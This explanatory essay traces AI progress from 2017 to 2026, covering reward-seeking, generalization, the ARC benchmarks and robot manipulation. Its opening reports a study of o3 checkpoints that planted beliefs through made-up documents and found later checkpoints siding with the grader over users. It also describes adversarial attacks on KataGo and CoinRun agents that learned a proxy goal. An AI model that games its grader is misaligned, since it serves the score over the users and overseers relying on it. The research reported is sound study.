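Irpan's boat collected points instead of finishing the race, but it had no information about who awarded them. A language model has information from its text data about graders, tests and training, so it could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

This is hard to detect, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to help the user usually give the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what the model believes, training it on made-up documents that present preferences as fact. Suppose they taught it only that graders prefer a compact style of Python code, and it began to write that way. It might be aiming for a high score, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. They therefore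 also taught it that users or developers want something different, so that it had to follow one preference or the other.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The run included no safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do without it, not how the released o3 would behave.

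*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should emerge, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely. If training includes 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them gets stronger in a thousandth of the practice, while reward-seeking can get stronger in all of it. With enough variety, reward-seeking can overtake such narrow habits even if it was very rare at the start.

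Varied training was also one of the remedies Irpan recommended in 2018. The prediction about reward-seeking still needs a direct test, because the o3 experiment compared amounts of training, not degrees of variety.

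## Skill at one task and ability at new ones, 2017 to 2026

Training with exact rewards made language models much better at the kinds of problems included in their training. It did not settle the skeptics' remaining claim, that winning a fixed game is weak evidence of general ability. To test that claim, researchers have to change the task after training and measure how much of the skill remains.

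### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks first made this argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), months before AlphaGo beat a professional. He returned to it in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), which lists confusing performance with competence as one of seven common mistakes.

People judge each other's abilities from small samples. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, a visitor assumes that she can also explain how to pay on the bus. This usually works because people who can do one of these things can nearly always do the other. MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), an edited version of Brooks's essay, points out that a person who says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park surely also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. A captioning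 program of 2017 could not answer any questions. Brooks thought people mistakenly made the same inference about programs that play games. He wrote that AlphaGo and Deep Blue did not know they were playing a game, and that a small change in the rules would have disrupted their play but not a person's.

The Frisbee example is out of date, because the leading models can now both caption the photo and answer the questions. But inferring ability at a new task from skill at another can still go wrong. A participant in the 2025 forum thread *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* asked a chatbot to think of a word and play hangman. The chatbot rejected A, E, I, O, U and Y, declared the game over and revealed that its word was "schmaltziness", which contains three of those letters. A person who can discuss the rules of hangman can also play it, but the chatbot had probably never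 picked a word, since many chatbots have no way to store a hidden word between messages.

### Local and extreme generalization

François Chollet offered a technical reason for such failures in *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras Blog in July 2017. He described a deep network as a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, fitted to many examples. It gives sensible answers for inputs close to those examples, which he called local generalization. People can also handle situations unlike any they have met, with little or no new data, by reasoning abstractly, which he called extreme generalization.

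Chollet's example was landing a rocket on the moon. A network that learned the launch settings from examples or rewards would need thousands or even millions of launches to cover the range of possible settings densely. People worked out the physics and needed only a few tries. In a companion essay, *The future of deep learning*, he added that changing the training method, including to reinforcement learning, would not help. He expected future systems to be more like computer programs, with reusable steps that can be recombined.

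Gary Marcus (2018) made a broader case half a year later in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He listed ten concerns, including that networks transfer poorly to new situations, can't easily use existing knowledge and don't distinguish causes from correlations. He concluded that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. He opened the paper with a remark by Chollet that vision and speech, where deep learning had achieved the most, had entered "diminishing returns territory".

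Marcus also disputed how people described DeepMind's Breakout program. He thought that, despite its tunneling trick, the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall, only learned responses that worked in one exact layout. An experiment had already tested a very similar claim.

### A higher paddle and a new wall

In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, a California AI company, trained DeepMind's A3C program on ordinary Breakout and then altered the game. They moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks in one version and put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen in another. A person would barely need to adjust to either change. A3C averaged about 1 point with the higher paddle, compared with about 41 for Vicarious's own program, and about 10 with the wall, compared with about 35.

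Vicarious's program learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball touches a brick, and used them to plan. It also had the advantage of being given a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to find them in the pixels. But A3C still averaged only about 11 and 8 when Kansky and colleagues gave it the same information, so seeing the objects was not its main difficulty.

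A changed layout is a harsh test for a program that has trained on only one. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI asked how much variety a program needs in training before it can handle a new layout. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A generator could produce as many levels as they wanted, so they could train on one set and test on another. Researchers routinely do this with image recognition but had rarely done it with Atari games.

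Agents practiced for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Those trained on fewer than 4,000 did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. A larger network and standard remedies for overfitting, such as randomly altering the images, narrowed the gap. When Cobbe and colleagues extended the idea to 16 different games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in some of them.

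A deep network can learn to play levels it has never seen if the training levels are varied enough, which partly answers Chollet and Marcus. Training in randomized simulators prepared robots for real friction in much the same way. But the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Varied training helps the program work in a wider range of situations, though someone still has to anticipate what will vary.

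Agents trained on CoinRun also failed in a less obvious way. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles skillfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, so the agents' good scores did not show which of the two they had learned.

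### Beating KataGo with bad Go

KataGo, a free Go program that learned largely through self-play, plays better than any person. Yet it sometimes fails to detect that a large group of stones is about to be captured, which a human champion can be expected to notice.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. The attacker searched ahead as AlphaZero does, except that it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo played at superhuman settings, and it still won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

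The attacker was not a good Go player, and amateurs could beat it. It won with a trick:

1. It placed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround them with a ring of its own stones.
2. It then gradually surrounded the ring from outside.
3. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late, and lost the whole group.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

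Self-play helps explain how such a weakness can survive millions of games. Both players are the same program, so if one misjudges rings, the other does too and never learns to exploit the mistake. Irpan had worried about programs that learn only from particular opponents, though he thought self-play mostly avoided the problem.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which stopped the original attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two of their own by training a new attacker against each:

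| Defense | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of network, the transformer | 78% |

The transformer result suggests that KataGo's network design did not cause the weakness. Some of the new attackers won with variations on the ring.

Despite these defeats, KataGo is strong at Go by any ordinary standard. Such positions almost never come up in normal play, and the attackers could practice on an opponent that never adapted. A human champion might also fall for an unfamiliar trick, but only once or twice. So even within a single fixed game, superhuman results did not imply the understanding they would in a person.

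### Chollet's measure of intelligence

By 2019 Chollet had turned his complaint into a definition. "On the Measure of Intelligence" argues that skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can buy skill in two ways. They can build in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of early chess machines did, or they can supply practically unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it has into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. In simplified form:

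intelligence = average over many tasks of [ w · G / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill at the task. G is the generalization difficulty, or how much of the solution the system could not have got from a simple rule that fits its training. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant information it received through experience. The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might receive.

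Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new card game, with w at 1 and G at 0.6. The first system's built-in knowledge (P) and experience (E) add up to 0.5, so it scores 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The second needed four times as much, a total of 2, so it scores 0.6/2, or 0.3.

A program that plays a fixed game scores low on this measure for another reason. If the test is the same game as the training, a rule that works in training also works in the test, so G is close to zero. That keeps the score close to zero however well the program plays.

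Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest possible program for a task, and no general method can find that length. The formula is also difficult to apply to language models, because their training text contains trillions of words and it is hard to decide how much of that was relevant to a given puzzle. Chollet's practical solution was a test that tries to limit P and E.

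### Solving one ARC puzzle

The test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), began with 1,000 puzzles made of colored squares on a grid. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every square correct. Each puzzle uses a different rule, and the puzzles assume only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry and containment.

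Willison (2024) shows a puzzle whose grid contains some rectangles and a few single blue squares. In the examples, blue lines appear between the single squares, and only the rectangles that a line crosses turn blue.

A new grid might have a blue square at each end of row 4, one rectangle covering part of rows 3 to 5, and another covering part of rows 8 to 10. To apply the rule, the solver would fill row 4 with blue and turn the whole first rectangle blue, including the parts in rows 3 and 5. The second rectangle would keep its color because no line reaches it. Most people find the rule in under a minute. A program can't retrieve it from earlier puzzles, so it has to form a hypothesis from two or three examples and check it.

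### Five slow years and o3

Language models improved greatly between 2020 and 2024, but barely on ARC. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, even the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. Programs built specially for ARC did better. The best entry in a 2020 contest scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and by late 2024 contestants had passed 50%, mostly by training a network further on each puzzle's examples.

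In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished puzzles. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle, which would put the larger one at about $3,400. It later raised the figure for the larger run to roughly $30,000 a puzzle, compared with a few dollars for a person to do the same puzzle.

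OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 scored 53% at a medium setting. By Chollet's own measure, the practice puzzles and the computing power both matter, because OpenAI used them to get the score. But developers could have trained earlier models on the same public puzzles, which contestants had been using for years.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 91%

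ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. They look similar to the earlier ones, but they often require combining several rules or deciding from context which rule applies. At least two people had solved each puzzle in two tries or fewer. The released version of o3 scored about 3%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the first ARC-AGI-2 contest, in which programs had to run on limited hardware with no internet connection. The best team scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) described the year's main advance as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. Many systems write a short program for each puzzle and check it by running it. Chollet's companion essay of 2017 had predicted systems that work more like programs, although in these systems a language model writes the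 programs.

A year later, the best system scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) credits it to Yi-Chia Chen. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that three other teams also passed 85%.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. The program searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things such as shapes and patterns. Case and Danger regard this as a little real problem-solving ability. Under Chollet's formula, however, the detectors count as built-in knowledge, so the program gets less credit for its score than one without them would.

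### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and returned to games. Its games have simple graphics and wait for the player to make each move, but they come with no instructions. The player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games used for scoring, which are kept hidden so that nobody can memorize them. In its Atari training, by contrast, DQN had the score from the start and weeks of practice at each game.

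It also measures efficiency directly. At launch, the score for a level depended on the square of the ratio of a skilled person's action count to the program's. A program that took ten times as many actions got (1/10)², or 1%, of the credit. A very low score could therefore mean either that a program failed or that it took many more actions than a skilled person.

The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, at 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (Kamradt, 2026, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8%. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called its game score scandalous. The contrast seemed an ideal example for Brooks, since anyone would expect a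 person who could prove the conjecture to manage a simple puzzle game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) instead attributed the low scores to the software that ran the test, which did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. One setting kept the reasoning, and the other condensed long histories to fit the model's context window. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with both settings on.

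The software around a model, called a harness, also changed the results of later models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. It also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

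ARC Prize's results of December 4, 2026, as Faisal gives them, show the same pattern:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but it is too strict a measure of what a model can do, because a person playing the games would remember their own reasoning. Brooks warned that people infer too much competence from a good performance, but they can also underestimate a model that performs badly, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% shows.

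### How the models play

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used it to track the game's state and plan its moves. More reasoning generally made a run cheaper, because better plans needed fewer moves.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using a much smaller open model on a single graphics processor. The agent tries short series of actions to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, and consults them later. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything the agent learns about the game is in those files and the text it is currently processing.

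Unlike DQN, these agents already have general skills from training and need to learn only the rules of the particular game. They explore like the agent in the chain example, which kept a record of what it had tried. As a result, GPT-6 Astra, at least, learns a new game faster than most people who are also new to it.

Success at commercial games is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the older Pokémon Blue in 2025, taking more than 400 hours on its second run. As far as anyone has reported, neither model had trained by playing the game, but the web is full of guides to both games. The ARC-AGI-3 games have no guides, but they are slower, smaller and less subject to chance than most things people do.

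In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world written in symbols. Astra's notes are good evidence that such models are useful, but weaker evidence that developers have to build the machinery for them separately, because a trained network can apparently write and use the symbols itself. OpenAI has published too little about Astra to be sure, and Marcus complained about this too. He suspected that Astra would do best where answers can be checked and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

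### What Chollet changed his mind about

In August 2024, Chollet argued in a talk, posted as *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, that language models could not reach general intelligence by growing larger. He thought they retrieved and applied memorized solutions. But *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes him as saying that models might adapt to something new if developers used them inside a search or let them keep learning during the task.

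Four months later he called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning roughly as AlphaZero searches through moves. OpenAI's researchers said o3 was a language model trained with more reinforcement learning.

So he gave up the view that systems based on language models could not adapt to new tasks, but still held that pretraining alone was insufficient. GPT-4.5's score of 10% supports that second view. He was also cautious about o3's score. In a post from January 2025 that Willison quotes, he says that passing the original ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", which is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but reveals little about how much of it a system has. He called the test the simplest he could design.

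For five years, people had treated ARC as a test of whether machines could reason about new problems at all. A test that can only distinguish no ability from some ability gives no further information once a system has passed. Chollet could reply that he had designed ARC to make that distinction, and that measuring the size of the gap required a different test.

### Replacing each solved test

Critics say that each time a program solves an ARC test, ARC Prize announces a harder one, so no result could ever count as success.

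| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0%, GPT-3 in 2020 | 87.5%, o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3%, o3 in 2025 | 91.25%, Chen's system in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43%, GPT-5.5 in May 2026 | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

Chollet answers that no single test was supposed to define general intelligence. ARC Prize describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people. The gap exists as long as someone can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can. This is a reasonable standard, and the series provides some evidence of how close AI is to meeting it. The first test lasted about five years, the second less than two and the third about five months.

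The fourth test may fit the standard less well. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to measure invention, meaning the creation of really new ideas. Many people would find that hard. If ordinary people can't pass the test easily, a machine's failure on it will not show the kind of gap that Chollet described.

A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge raised the opposite objection, that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be irrelevant because companies could train a model on large numbers of similar games. This is Chollet's own argument, that heavy training can produce skill at a task without ability at new ones, applied to his test. Keeping the test games hidden stops models from memorizing them but not from practicing on similar games, and the leading companies don't publish what they train on. The large effect of the harness suggests that remembering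 earlier moves was a major obstacle for these models, but it doesn't show how they acquired the skills they used once they could remember.

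## Handling objects in homes and workplaces, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Brooks put handling objects near the top of his list of things that AI could hardly do. In 1977 he had programmed a robot arm at Stanford whose hand had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. Forty years later his company was selling a hand of the same basic design. In warehouses, robots brought the shelves to one place, but people still picked out and packed each item. Researchers had made very little progress on robots that could handle floppy things, such as cloth or meat, or help a person into bed.

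Brooks also brought up the reach grabber, a plastic stick with two fingers that people use to pick things up without bending. Its user can't feel with the tips and can make only one grasping motion, yet he thought a person using one was more dexterous than any robot hand ever built. He meant to show how far behind robots were, but the comparison also implies that better control could get much more out of simple hands. Much of the progress since then has come that way, and many of the robots that now fold laundry and pack parcels still have two-fingered hands.

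### How a pretrained network moves an arm

Much of the recent work uses vision-language-action models, which are pretrained networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and output robot movements. One of them is π0.7, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works:

1. The developers start from a network that has already trained on images and text. Theirs is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, which can already recognize a spoon and knows what people use one for.
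2. People control robots remotely (teleoperation) to demonstrate tasks, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands.
3. The network trains to produce the recorded commands when it receives the images, joint positions and instruction. A smaller attached network, with 860 million weights, generates the movements.
4. On the robot, the network outputs 50 movements at a time, which is one second's worth on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new batch based on newer images.

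The third step has a complication, because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a cup 10 centimeters to its left and half pass it 10 centimeters to its right. A network that minimizes its average squared error will steer straight into the cup. π0.7 avoids this with a method called flow matching, which in its standard form mixes each recorded movement a with random noise ε:

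x = (1 − τ)ε + τa

where τ runs from 0 to 1. The network sees x and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to a real movement. To act, it starts with fresh noise and follows its own predictions in five small steps. Depending on the noise, it ends up on the left route or the right one, and rarely in the middle.

This is mostly imitation, like the first stage of AlphaGo's training, whereas robots learned to walk by trial and error in a simulator.

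### From RT-2 to π0.5

Google DeepMind's RT-2 showed in July 2023 that pretraining on the web could help a robot. It represented each movement as a short string of numbers, so a network that produced text could produce movements in the same way. Its training demonstrations came from 13 robots used for 17 months in an office kitchen. Over about 6,000 trials, its success rate with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms was 62%, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1.

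RT-2 could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, a task nobody had demonstrated to it. But it learned no new physical skills from the web, only new ways to use the skills in its demonstrations. The largest version was also slow, choosing only one to three movements per second.

Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, followed in October 2024. It trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and could send 50 commands a second, fast enough to fold clothes. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a public version in their own laboratory without training it further. Over more than 300 trials with tasks they chose, the robot got through 42% of a task on average and sometimes froze halfway.

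The company's next model, π0.5, controlled wheeled robots with two arms. In April 2025 the company reported tests in three real homes that were not in the training data, where the robots put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. The developers also varied the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100, the model did nearly as well in a new place as a version trained on data from that place. These tests gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they do not show that a robot could clean a kitchen without mistakes.

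Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics (March 2025) on its Gemini 2.0 model. After extra training on six long tasks, including folding an origami fox, it succeeded 79% of the time on average. It packed a lunch box correctly in every trial, a task that took over two minutes. On shorter tasks, it usually needed no more than 100 demonstrations to succeed over 70% of the time.

### Learning from practice and from bad examples

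A robot that only imitates people gets little experience of recovering from its own mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to imitation in a model called π*0.6. A second network learned to estimate, from any point in a task, how many more steps the robot would need to finish. The developers used these estimates to label the robot's movements during practice by whether they had gone better than expected. They then trained the policy on both good and bad movements, labeled as such, and asked it for good ones when it ran on the robot. People also took over at times to correct errors.

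Adding reinforcement learning after imitation more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks and cut failures by about half. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Irpan had suggested this order in 2018, and it had already worked for language models. Rewards were still slow and laborious to collect, since each attempt took place in real time and people judged whether it had worked.

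The π0.7 model learned from records of this practice. Ai and colleagues report that it matched the separately trained versions of π*0.6 at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, without extra training for any of these tasks. It could learn from failures because each recording was labeled with its speed, a quality grade from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the model runs on a robot, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

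The researchers tested whether the labels mattered by training eight models on recordings of people folding shirts and shorts. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, each time with and without labels. More data kept helping when it was labeled, even though its average quality fell, but adding the worse recordings without labels could make the robot worse.

They also tried 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model, each with three to six instructions. The model followed instructions far more reliably than π0.5 and π0.6. Across the whole study, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. At that lower rate, a job of three unfamiliar tasks in a row would succeed 22% to 51% of the time.

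The model's most impressive result was folding a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, even though all the folding demonstrations had come from other robots, mostly much lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms, whereas people using the lighter ones had usually approached it at an angle. Matching teleoperators is a much lower standard than matching people who fold with their own hands.

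The robot still needed a person's help with longer new tasks. It could not put a sweet potato in an air fryer when told only to cook it, but it could when someone talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken steps, and with that model giving the instructions, the robot did about as well without a person's help.

It is uncertain how new such tasks were. Ai and colleagues had collected no robot demonstrations of the air fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a dataset of this size for everything related to a test. Chollet's distinction between skill from heavy training and ability at new tasks is therefore as hard to apply to robots as it is to language models.

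Outside developers can now try such models. Physical Intelligence says that in October 2026 it opened a test version of a service for training its latest models on a customer's data and running them on the customer's robots.

### Laundry and parcels

Paid work tests a robot better than trials in a company's own laboratory, because the robot has to handle whatever customers bring in. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its π0.6 model. Weave Robotics uses a robot to fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra uses robots to pack online orders in American warehouses. Both companies have remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck.

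RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the laundry robot worked without human help 92% of the time, and that the warehouse rate was 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. A warehouse robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Over eight hours, that would leave about 17 minutes of human control, compared with 38 minutes at the laundry robot's rate.

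Such percentages matter for costs. If a robot needs help for a fraction h of the time, one remote worker can look after at most 1/h robots:

- at 92% autonomy, 1/0.08, or about 12 robots
- at 96.4% autonomy, 1/0.036, or about 28 robots

The real numbers must be lower because two robots will sometimes need help at once. Better data can raise the numbers. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the general stage of training, the robot needed half as many interventions per load of laundry.

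These are customers' accounts on a supplier's website, and neither compares the cost of the work with that of human labor. But in 2018 Brooks had listed handling cloth and packing orders among the things robots could not do, and eight years later customers were paying for robots that did both with occasional help.

In 2025, Amazon engineers described a larger deployment, of a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves. It had put away more than 500,000 items at about the same speed as people. The robot has a specialized gripper, measures the forces it meets and works mainly on the shelves that people find hardest to reach. It does only this job, whereas a vision-language-action model can switch tasks when given a new instruction.

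### Humanoids in paid work

Most of the robots described so far have arms on a table or a wheeled base. Makers of humanoids argue that a robot with a human shape could take over jobs designed for people without anyone rebuilding the workplace. By the end of 2025, a few humanoids had done such jobs for long periods, according to the companies involved:

| Robot and site | Work | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
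| Agility Robotics' Digit, a warehouse in Georgia | moving plastic bins | over 100,000 bins from mid-2024 to November 2025 |
| Figure's Figure 02, a BMW factory in South Carolina | placing sheet metal parts for welding | over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours |

Figure's numbers work out to about 72 parts an hour. Both jobs repeat the same few movements with rigid objects, and neither requires much dexterity. UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

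The market research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Many buyers wanted them for research, education or entertainment, so the total is a poor measure of how much paid work the robots did.

Robots are further behind in homes than in workplaces. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried one, a person controlled it remotely for every task. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned for its staff to operate the robot for chores it had not learned, which would also produce training data.

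In January 2026 Brooks listed reasons to disbelieve what the chief executives of many humanoid companies were promising. The first was that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work. That claim was too broad, since Agility's Digit had been moving bins for a paying customer for over a year. Brooks also quoted people in the industry who were nearly as cautious as he was. Agility's chief technology officer said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Weave's chief executive compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

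### Brooks on touch

Brooks had set out his objections more fully a few months earlier in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Humanoid makers often point out that networks trained on huge amounts of data replaced hand-designed methods for speech, images and language, and they expect the same to happen with robot hands. Brooks replied that in all three cases engineers had first chosen the right input. Speech programs cut sound into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies. Image networks look for the same patterns in every part of a picture. Language models receive text as pieces from a set of roughly 50,000 for English.

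These methods also built on older inventions for recording and sending sound, pictures and words. No comparable invention can record what a hand feels and play it back.

People depend on touch more than they realize. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled the matches and took four times as long, even though she could still see what she was doing and feel the rest of her hand.

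Brooks complained that developers were collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on videos of people doing chores, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. Teleoperation is only a little better, because operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

He also thought that developers might be training robots to learn the wrong thing. A policy picks each action from the current sensor readings, whereas a person often follows a plan and uses touch to adjust it. With less confidence, he suggested that learning might be the wrong approach altogether. He expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

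Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. He writes that investors have asked him why the company bothers making them when humanoids are about to take over. But his factual claims about touch are easy to check and largely correct.

### What robots can do without it

The best reply to Brooks comes from tasks that robots have completed without touch sensors. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday challenges, such as cleaning a window with spray and paper towels, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. Brooks cited the list as evidence of how much humanoids could not do, and Holson expected the challenges to remain unsolved for years. Scientific American reports that a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of the 15 within months.

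Physical Intelligence trained its model further on tasks such as making a sandwich, but the robot succeeded in only about half of its attempts. The company presented the tasks as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. By April 2026, its π0.7 model could make the sandwich and turn a shirt inside out without separate training for each.

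The π0.7 model gets only camera images and joint positions, so how does a robot press hard enough to spread peanut butter? Part of the answer is that a motor controller can behave like a spring:

F = k(x* − x)

where x* is the position in the command, x is the position the finger has actually reached, and k is the stiffness. If k is 500 newtons per meter and the command puts the finger one centimeter inside a solid object, the finger presses with 5 newtons. A teleoperator learns to send such commands, and a network can copy them without ever measuring a force. Cameras on the wrists also show cloth stretching or an object starting to slip.

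This works less well when the hand blocks the view or the right force varies from one object to the next. Brooks's favorite example is identifying an object in a pocket or bag by feel, which a system that depends on cameras cannot do. Holson himself had pointed out that folding towels requires little force, allows errors of one to three centimeters and lets the robot see its grip.

A reader who commented on the essay noted that skeptics had also said a network could not master language without access to the things words refer to. Language models became fluent anyway, so the reader suggested that video might be enough to teach robots to use their hands. The reader acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because people had already written the text, whereas companies have to create most of the data on handling objects, and an error in the physical world can break something.

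Some developers seem to agree with Brooks about touch. Two weeks after his essay, Figure announced a new humanoid with a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that it said could detect the weight of a paper clip. Amazon's stowing robot already measured force. Still, touch has proved less necessary for many household tasks than the essay suggests, though it may well be needed for the rest. Brooks judges humanoid makers by their promise of a machine that can do any manual job, and even π0.7 is far from meeting that standard.

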